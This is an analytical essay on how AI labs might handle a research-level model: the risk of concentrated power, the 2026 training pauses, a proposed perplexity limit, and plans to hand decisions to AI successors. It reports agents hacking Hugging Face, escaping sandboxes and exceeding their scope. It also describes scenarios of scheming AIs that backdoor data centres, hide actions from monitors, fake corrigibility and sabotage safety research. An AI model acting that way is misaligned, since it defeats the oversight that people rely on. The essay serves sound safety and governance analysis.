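Good security limits how many people can use the model, which makes the main objection to this option worse. Stix and colleagues warn that highly capable internal systems could let a company accumulate power that nobody outside detects or restrains, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The argument has several steps:

1. A few people decide what the strongest system works on.
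2. It gives them expert labour that nobody outside can hire.
3. They use that labour to build better AI, and the gap widens.
4. They turn the gap into economic or political power.
5. Outsiders find out too late to stop them.

For now, executives can't direct a lab as they please. Maria Curi's item in Fried and Mills' Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their bosses, and whose support the companies would need for any deal with the government or with each other. These researchers have influence because the companies can't build better models without them. A research-level system would take much of that influence away, since executives could use another copy of the model to replace a researcher who refused a task. I expect this part of the argument to grow stronger as the technology improves.

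The claim that nobody else could hire such labour is weaker while two companies have similar capabilities. OpenAI's October collection included a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, about six weeks before Alpöge published his full proof. This suggests that neither company had a monopoly on this kind of work, though the comparison is rough because they may have put very different amounts of effort into the problem. It makes little difference to everyone else, because a hospital or a university can't hire either company's unreleased model.

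Whether the gap widens depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly rivals catch up. If rivals stay within a few months, a company has little time to use its advantage.

Turning research ability into power is the most speculative step. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, and a company with brilliant ideas still needs factories, customers and permits to act on most of them. But a system that finds flaws in software, trades on financial markets or plans a political campaign needs less from the outside world, and could give its owner an advantage within weeks. Governments can also intervene. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This limits the companies' power but gives a different small group control over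 who benefits.

Outsiders can learn something about the model from employees who talk to journalists and from companies announcing their successes, but much less than they could by using it. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. He was relying on anonymous sources in a news story. Staff are also more likely to report a model that misbehaves than one that quietly does what their employer wants.

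Defenders of internal-only use reply that broad release is also dangerous. AI Lab Watch argues that if many groups had the weights, misuse and conflict between states would become more likely, and agreements that depend on few parties having the technology would become impossible. Release also would not necessarily spread power evenly. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of the model than a university can, so it would still have far more expert labour.

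Staged access avoids some of these dangers, but the lab still decides who gets in and what they may do. Unlike publishing discoveries, staged access lets outsiders use the system for their own purposes and see what it can do. A lab that keeps its model inside could partly make up for the lack of access by letting outside scientists propose problems, although it would still choose which ones to run.

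The lab could also divide control within the company. Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use the system and for what, levels of access based on need, a team to monitor use, and a board to supervise decisions about internal deployment. These measures would make it harder for one employee to misuse the system in secret, but would do less to restrain a chief executive who can rewrite the rules or dismiss the board. Their protection therefore depends heavily on who appoints the board's members and whether they can see what the system is working on.

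## Slow down or stop until safety work catches up

A lab that keeps its strongest model to itself can still use it to train a stronger one. People who want safety work to catch up first often call for a pause, but they use the word for four different things:

- Holding back a release. Customers don't get the model, but staff can go on using it and training its successor.
- Suspending internal use. Staff and automated agents stop running the model, or stop using it for certain kinds of work.
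- Halting a training run. That model stops improving, though the lab can still use the versions it has and train others.
- Agreeing on an industry-wide limit. Several developers promise not to pass some level of capability until they have met a condition.

In 2026, OpenAI held back a release, suspended internal use and halted training. By late November, no group of labs had agreed on a common limit.

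### What the labs stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pauses came after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* dates them to 20 July, when the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

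OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, the restart date given in its *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted at the time that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

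On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and prioritized safety and alignment work. It began releasing Astra 27 days later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly delay a model because of worries about its hacking abilities.

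OpenAI used some of this time to build a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

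The restrictions on Astra did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. The Next Web reports, citing the company's own figures, that computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. Computing power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. If OpenAI wanted to contain its most dangerous model, moving work to weaker ones was a reasonable result. But a pause meant to slow AI research would also have to limit total computing power.

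OpenAI began a broader pause around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

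During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

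OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 17 November, Willison was discussing early reactions to a successor he called Astra 6.2, so the gap lasted about seven weeks at most.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work over the summer, after its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

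All of these pauses were short. The companies mostly used them to repair weaknesses their engineers knew how to find and fix, such as a badly configured network. We therefore have little evidence about what a lab would do about a problem it couldn't solve in a few weeks.

### Pachocki's case for slowing down

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

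He begins with how labs make these systems. They repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system. A large training run is therefore an experiment, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run it. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI doing more and more of the work.

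A safe model would have to apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it met there. Pachocki describes two main ways in which labs try to achieve this, and a weakness in each:

- A lab can reward the model during RL for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that were plainly out of scope.
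- A lab can choose training text that encourages good behaviour from the start. If it then trains the model hard on very difficult goals, the model may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of which values will carry over, so labs have to watch what their models do. OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning directly, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it.

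Pachocki reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning is getting less reliable. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with readings from inside the network. But he still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

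Pachocki also concedes that the other side has a good argument. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Somebody may train an agent to do harm, and it may go well beyond what its operator wanted. AI may also help people make engineered pathogens. Defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Pachocki answers that labs must not let this need become "an excuse for recklessness".

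That answer doesn't tell a lab how fast to go. The experience of Anthropic's security partners helps a little. By June they were finding flaws faster than they could get them patched, so more people to review and install fixes would have helped them more than a smarter model. However, later models found bugs that earlier ones had missed, and attackers will eventually get those models too. The defensive argument is therefore a fairly convincing reason to keep up with likely attackers, but a weaker reason to get further ahead of them.

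Another of Pachocki's reasons not to stop altogether is that much of the progress on alignment has depended on general progress in AI. For instance, researchers could not monitor a model's reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing. He therefore wants labs to direct their increasingly automated research towards alignment, and to slow down together when they need more confidence in their safeguards.

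OpenAI's research priorities make slowing down harder. Pachocki says the company is focusing on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that researchers collectively should probably not greatly accelerate AI research, but he thinks OpenAI can't leave the race on its own.

### From slowing down to stopping

Many people inside the labs had already asked for outside help with that race. In late July, more than 1,000 staff from all the major AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). They urged the US government to slow development so that safety and security measures could catch up, ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports. Pachocki was among the signatories.

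In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, says that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support.

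It is less clear what Anthropic changed as a result. thezvi points out that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company also kept training new models during the summer and autumn. Amodei could consistently believe that everyone should slow down and that Anthropic should not do so alone. If so, his essay is poor evidence that Anthropic has slowed.

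Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Six people told The Irish Times' source that workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays Axios, reports that by November staff and executives disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to stop training increasingly powerful models.

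Pachocki's own premises could support a case for stopping. If nobody can predict what the next model will do, and the best tool for monitoring it is getting worse, training the model more slowly may only postpone the danger. Slowing down helps if safety research makes progress in the meantime, and he isn't sure that it will.

The main difficulty is that some safety research needs stronger models. A lab that stopped training could still learn a lot from the models it has, but it might not encounter the problems that appear only in more capable ones. It would also need a condition that would justify restarting. Without one, staff who think the risk is low will press to restart after a few months, and those who think it is high may never agree.

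### A common limit

In a post for OpenAI on 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to set such conditions for the whole industry, using a measure called perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It scores well if it gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

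perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token given the earlier tokens))

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logs are about −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which add up to −4.159. Dividing by 3 and changing the sign gives 1.386, and exp(1.386) gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

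Labs usually report the number before the last step, here 1.386, which they call log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code, the test OpenAI relies on most today. The perplexities below are calculated from those scores, assuming natural logs.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
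| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, productive use of written reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities that he can't predict |

He prefers this measure partly because it stays useful as models improve. A test that GPT-2 could attempt is useless for a modern model, but labs can still measure how well the modern model predicts text. The measure also works regardless of how much of the research AI does. A limit on computing power would miss better algorithms, which let a lab train a stronger model with the same chips. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said perplexity was a much better basis than computing power, though perhaps not exactly the right one. A lab can also measure prediction during training and stop before the model crosses a line.

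Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses one. They would also look for flaws in the safety cases for those models, meaning the structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular use is acceptably safe. He also proposes common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit.

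### What perplexity can miss

Perplexity scores from different labs are hard to compare because they depend on how each lab's software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives an eight-letter word a probability of 1/16. If the software treats the word as one token, the perplexity is 16. If it splits the word into two pieces and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model has predicted the word equally well. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower the score.

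Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested a fairly simple fix for this problem, which is to measure bits per byte. This divides the model's total uncertainty by the length of the text. In the example, that is 4 bits over 8 letters, or 0.5, however the word is split. Microsoft has also shown that models can be compared directly. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi notes that Microsoft, unlike most competitors, had access to the test text and used the same tokeniser.

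The choice of text is harder to fix. A lab that trains on a lot of code will do better on a code test than one that doesn't, even if its model is no more capable in general. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's code test is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. Everyone would have to see enough of a shared test to trust it, without anyone training on it. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score better on many of them when the words in the training data overlap more with the test's.

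A bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although in the almost three years between them OpenAI made its models much more useful through RL and longer reasoning. Pachocki admits that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and giving it tools should do the same. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A lab at the limit would have a strong incentive to put more effort into RL, which is where some of the worrying behaviour of 2026 appeared. The proposal would therefore depend heavily on the "other measurements", which Pachocki doesn't specify.

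The scores also get harder to interpret as they fall. No model can predict all text perfectly, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A gap of 0.02 might be trivial at a high score but very important near the floor.

It is also unclear how closely a model's perplexity score tracks the abilities people worry about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's mathematical results came with a lower score but doubts that this shows a causal link, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which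 abilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity would therefore be a precaution, set without knowing at what score models become dangerous.

### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki gives neither the first limit nor a date for it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't propose stopping there. This is the most important omission, because a limit has no effect until somebody reaches it. If the labs keep training during a year of negotiations, they may agree on a limit that their own models have already passed.

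The milestone is equally vague. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone would be, how to measure it, or who would verify it. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could mean a method that catches most deliberate deception, or merely a new product that a lab considers an improvement. A lab that wanted to continue would favour the second reading because it is easier to meet.

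Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called on other companies to publish theirs. Microsoft had done so, but Anthropic had not. thezvi suggests securities law may explain some of Anthropic's delay, because the company was in a post-listing quiet period until 14 December and might face legal claims over any number it released.

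### Whether rivals would stop

The usual objection to any pause is that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, its rivals would take the lead and it would lose much of its influence over how the technology develops. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The Irish Times reports that Chinese start-ups have competitive models, and that US companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree to slow down together. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might slow its work along with several other labs, but that some of those labs might refuse.

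Defenders of a slowdown reply that this is an argument for coordination. Few of them think one company's restraint would be enough, which is why the staff letter went to the US government. Pachocki wants labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A government could also address the antitrust problem by requiring the slowdown. But the Trump administration opposed broad restrictions, and in November the new Democratic majorities in Congress had not yet taken office.

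Public measurements could help labs trust each other, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its competitors are slowing down too. OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other developers to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now, though, companies measure their own models, and a company that wanted to cheat could leave its best model out of the published results.

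Pachocki also thinks that racing regardless of the consequences is absurd once people take the stakes seriously. Winning is worth little if the winner can't control the system. That is a good reason for a lab not to build something it believes it can't control, but it doesn't protect anyone from a less worried competitor.

The pauses of 2026 suggest that a lab can withstand short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks in the summer and again for 11 days in September, and still released Astra and a successor. These pauses don't show that a lab could withstand stopping for a year.

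An agreement among US companies might be easier to reach than a global one. Mint reports that Altman linked the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that six US companies signed in September. No Chinese developer signed it, but a slowdown by the leading labs would also give open-weight developers that rely on distillation less to copy.

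## Use the system to build a trustworthy successor, then hand decisions to it

A pause is meant to give human researchers time for safety work, but if that work would take them decades, even a long pause may not be enough. Some people therefore want the research-level system to do most of that work and its successor to decide how to proceed.

A handoff is the point at which people let AI systems make important decisions, including decisions about AI, without checking each one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a full handoff in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). The AIs would do nearly all the work of building better successors, handle outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and choose the overall strategy. People would still decide long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would also have to stay corrigible, which means letting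 people correct and change them.

### How the plan works

The plan has four steps:

1. The lab stops making its models more capable once they are roughly as good as top human experts.
2. It puts those models to work on alignment, while guarding against the possibility that they are hostile.
3. It uses the results to build a successor that people have good reason to trust.
4. It hands decisions to that successor before anybody builds AI far beyond human level.

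Greenblatt expects AIs near human level to be very fast already, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people, so a lab with a lead would gain little by pushing on to cleverer ones instead of stopping there. Cleverer models would also be harder to check and more likely to scheme, that is, to behave well so that nobody catches them pursuing goals of their own.

In the second step, the lab relies on AI control, a set of monitoring methods and access limits meant to prevent serious damage even if the models attempt it. AI Lab Watch describes how this could fail. A model that writes software for its own data centre adds a backdoor and takes over the computers there. It then fakes some of what the engineers see when they log in. Unaware of this, they keep improving the model for another month, until it is strong enough to act openly.

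The successor needs good judgement as well as good intentions, because an honest model can still give bad advice on a question nobody can check, such as whether an alignment method will keep working in a much smarter system. Greenblatt's target is judgement comparable to that of the best human safety researchers, which would have to stay that good over the equivalent of decades of work.

Anthropic described a trial-and-error procedure for this step in 2025. The lab audits the model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel. If it sees warning signs, it looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again. If it keeps failing in the same way, it changes its plans and tries to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. A lab that retries until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing audits but not trustworthy, so the procedure depends heavily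 on the quality of the audits.

Greenblatt hopes the first AIs that labs hand decisions to won't have to be perfect. If they are good enough, they will make their successors wiser and better aligned, and those successors will do the same for the next generation. He calls the range of starting points from which this would work a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get into.

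Even inside the basin, keeping each generation trustworthy takes effort that a reckless rival can spend on raw capability. Greenblatt thinks this extra effort could be negligible, or as much as ten times the effort that goes into capability. To see what that would do to a lead, assume two labs with equal resources, whose progress is proportional to the effort they put into capability:

- If the leader spends equally on both, it moves at half the rival's speed. A three-month lead lasts six months.
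- If it spends ten times as much on trustworthiness, it moves at one eleventh of the rival's speed. The same lead lasts 3.3 months, and the leader has made only about nine days of progress by the end.

The AIs might also help gain more time, for example by helping to negotiate agreements or by giving rivals better alignment methods. Given a good start and a lead of about a month, Greenblatt puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks above 90%, though he adds a question mark to the figure.

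### Three versions of the plan

AI Lab Watch calls this the best plan it has heard and credits Greenblatt for much of it. It tells labs to assume that building AIs they can safely defer to will take 5 to 10 years after AGI. No lab has a lead that long, so a lab following the plan would inform the US government and try to persuade it to enforce a delay on everyone. The AIs would need enough wisdom to handle difficult practical questions, such as what to do about the AI situation as a whole, but they wouldn't have to work out humanity's ultimate values. They could also ask people for help.

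Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes a different ending in his 2024 essay "The Checklist". He divides the future into three chapters, the second beginning when AI can replace people in any job that can be done remotely. By the end of that chapter, he writes, the lab must have fully solved alignment or a nearly equivalent problem, such as making AI reliably corrigible. After that, he expects governments to be so heavily involved that the lab has few major decisions left.

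Greenblatt objected that Bowman offered few concrete ideas for a complete solution, and that the ones Greenblatt could think of himself would probably fail. He also worried that a government that believed alignment was solved might build vastly superhuman AI as soon as it could. He wants a delay of perhaps five years or more. He also thinks his own target is easier to reach, because a lab would only have to align AIs of roughly human ability, and those AIs would then decide whether and how to go further.

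Joshua Clymer's playbook for an imaginary lab called Magma describes three acceptable end states. Magma could make human safety researchers obsolete and defer to their AI replacements. It could help bring about a long, coordinated pause. Or it could destroy itself, giving up its place at the frontier.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, discuss an option similar to the last one. A lab would stop scaling and let its rivals overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whichever company was in the lead. It would also show governments how seriously it took the danger. The rivals might not use the research, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is a convenient thing for a lab to believe. They don't expect chief executives to agree to this.

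### How much time there would be

The steps look very different if the lab has ten years to carry them out rather than two months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by political will, and adds a Plan E for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
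| B | US government backing | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Little support, but a small team inside the company gets some computing power | No agreed delay |
| E | Almost none | None set aside |

Under Plan C, the company aims for a quick handoff that may well be "janky". Under Plan D, the team can't stop the company from training stronger models, so it tries to get useful research out of existing ones and prepare for a handoff that might plausibly be safe. Under Plan E, people would do better to work on building political will.

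Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the spread shows how much he thinks time and political support matter. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, an approach that relies heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. A company following Plan C would have to stop for at least two months, with a rival close behind, to work on problems it might not be able to solve.

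### Where to pause

A lab with only a few months to spare has to decide when to use them. Greenblatt and Larsen address this question in the alignment roadmap, a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are two of its six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The main scenario, also called Plan A, is a recommendation that depends on a deal between governments. The roadmap is for a responsible company that has no such deal and leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months.

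The roadmap begins with a preparation period that lasts until AI roughly triples the output of a lab's researchers. From then on, the models are useful enough to speed up safety work but perhaps also capable enough to scheme. The lab keeps scaling under tight control, then pauses at what the roadmap calls Min-H, the lowest level of ability at which a handoff could work. A model at this level could take over AI research and ongoing safety research if it were aligned. During the pause, the lab has to find out whether it is.

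Greenblatt and Larsen choose this point for two reasons. If the lab stopped earlier, it would spend its scarce months with weaker assistants and get less done. If it went further, the models would be more dangerous but not much more useful, because people would still have to understand the research before relying on it. The choice also depends on control working up to Min-H, which they expect but aren't sure of.

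They would change the stopping point in several cases:

- If control seems likely to fail before Min-H, the lab might pause sooner. Even so, they think a company with little time should probably accept some of this risk to save its months for the handoff.
- A lab with an unusually large lead can stop early and still have time left at Min-H.
- If security is so poor that Chinese developers advance mostly by stealing American work, US labs lose little by slowing to China's pace.
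- If a lab has good evidence that its methods prevent scheming in stronger models too, it can go further before pausing.

It is hard to tell in advance where Min-H lies. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times. Safety research would probably speed up less, because more of it is conceptual and hard to check. Greenblatt roughly estimates its speed-up as the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6, so AI that made AI research 15 times faster would make safety research only about 5 times faster.

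The lab shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because the AIs will need some of it after the handoff. Each extra week of pausing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of handing over to a bad system by more than it raises the danger from rivals. Signs of scheming therefore favor a longer pause, and a competitor that is catching up fast favors a shorter one.

The roadmap is presented as a very rough draft and doesn't claim to make a lab safe. It says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of following it. It still recommends this plan to companies with little time, because it considers their alternatives worse.

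### The case for handing off early

People who argued for early handoff in 2026 said that a lab in this position should hand over decisions as soon as its models are good enough. The lab's own system might be scheming, and something outside the lab might go wrong while people are still checking the system's work. Careful checking lowers the first risk but raises the second.

Suppose a rival is three months from a runaway acceleration in AI research. To deal with that, the leading lab needs much stronger AI, and building it safely requires breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of how agents behave, and philosophy. If people would take 25 to 125 years to make those breakthroughs, they would need 100 to 500 times as long as the lab has.

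AIs might be able to go that fast. In the argument, AIs gain a factor of 50 from thinking faster than people and a factor of 3 from working around the clock. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 adds only another factor of 10 to 20, because output doesn't grow in proportion to numbers. The combined speedup is 1,500 to 3,000, well above the 500 required, but waiting for experiments would slow them down.

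People can't check work at anything like that rate. Checking just 1% of a 25-year research programme at their own pace would take them the entire three months. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers had about three days of agent work to deal with for each day of their own work, and this argument requires at least a hundred. Methods such as debate, in which AIs criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, might let supervised AIs work ten times as fast as people. That would produce two and a half years of progress in three months, but the lab needs at least 25 years of progress in that time.

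Delay can also lead to more delay. If checks take so long that a lab's current models can no longer finish the work in time, the lab has to train stronger ones. Training them uses up more of its lead, and stronger models are harder to trust, so the lab has less time for a harder job. Greenblatt suspects companies will fall into this pattern because handing decisions to AI sounds more frightening than training a slightly better model.

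### What the argument depends on

The length of the lead matters most. The table shows how many times faster than people the AIs would have to work if the lead were longer.

| Time available | For 25 years of work | For 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 times | 500 times |
| 1 year | 25 times | 125 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 42 times |
| 10 years | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |

With a rival three years behind, supervised AIs working ten times as fast as people could do 30 years' worth of research. That covers the low estimate, so the lab could keep people in charge throughout. The high estimate is about four times as much, but even if it is right, the lab could spend a year or two testing the system before handing over decisions, and handing them over in the first month would be reckless. With the ten years of Plan A, supervised AIs could finish all but the largest version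 of the task.

The estimate of 25 to 125 years of work is a guess. Nobody has derived it from a list of problems and how long each would take. If five years were enough, a lab with a three-month lead would need a 20-fold speed-up, and it could come much closer to that with people still checking the work.

The argument also depends on AIs with roughly human-level judgement being good enough for this purpose, and AIs with clearly worse judgement being useless for it. Greenblatt thinks AIs as sensible as several well-known safety researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree a great deal. He expects evidence to settle many of their disagreements, and AIs could pursue several strategies at once. If weaker AIs could do the work in small pieces that people can check, there would be less reason to hand over everything.

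A lab also has to believe that larger models are more likely to scheme. This is plausible but could be wrong. Bad behavior often comes from carelessly designed training tasks, and a larger model that learns from fewer examples could train on a smaller, better set. In that case, the lab might be safer with the larger model.

Finally, the argument is about a well-intentioned lab that is willing to slow down. A company that mainly wanted to win could use the same reasoning to justify skipping inconvenient tests. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, partly because the AIs' work would be too complex for people to understand. Someone who agrees with him could reasonably conclude that the race has to end before any handoff, because an early handoff would leave people understanding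 even less.

### Trust that is hard to withdraw

If a lab hands its data centres to a scheming system, it probably won't get a second chance. The system would train its own successors, and nobody would check how. Greenblatt says a lab would be more likely to recover from a weaker schemer than from a stronger one, but he doesn't consider this a promising hope. Corrigibility is meant to let people take decisions back, but a schemer would only pretend to be corrigible.

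The numerical argument leaves out a reason to wait. It counts a disaster in the first month as no worse than one in the sixth, but during those five months the rival might suffer a setback or governments might intervene. If the lab has already handed control to a schemer, it can't benefit from either.

Even a well-aligned system might be hard to replace. Once AIs have made months of decisions that nobody followed in detail, people who wanted to take back control would first have to understand what had happened, while competitors kept advancing.

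Some of the evidence for trusting the successor also comes from the system that helped build it, which may have designed the tests, run them and summarised the results. Greenblatt and Larsen rank sabotage of safety research second among the dangers to guard against, after the planting of hidden loyalties in future models. A scheming system could do either while producing a great deal of useful work.

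*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers a system that performs six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once it gets the job of building its successor. A long record of good behaviour wouldn't reveal such a plan. The post suggests that developers might be able to detect the system's thoughts of defecting. They could also use a varied group of AIs that tend to fail in different ways, so that each can notice and repair the others' faults. A varied group helps only to the extent that the AIs differ. If they share a base model and similar training, they may also share the most important fault, and a lab with a few months to spare is unlikely to have several independently built models.

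Even AIs that aren't scheming may be worst at the judgement a handoff most requires, which is about strategy and philosophy. Companies train models hardest on work that is easy to score, such as code that either runs or doesn't, and this kind of judgement has no such score. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers agreed that making AIs philosophically competent could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Researchers could train for this ability deliberately, which would let a lab hand decisions to a model that is weaker in other respects. However, better strategic reasoning might also make a scheming model more dangerous or help someone use the system to seize power.

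The lab could reduce all these risks by handing over decisions gradually. Redwood Research's post describes partial deference, in which people trust AIs with some tasks but keep others, such as strategic choices, until later models have earned more trust. However, a company could then hand over control without ever deciding to, if its staff approve more and more work they no longer follow and their approval stops being a real check. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this to happen by default, and they would prefer that a lab measure how close it is to handing over control and make the decision openly.

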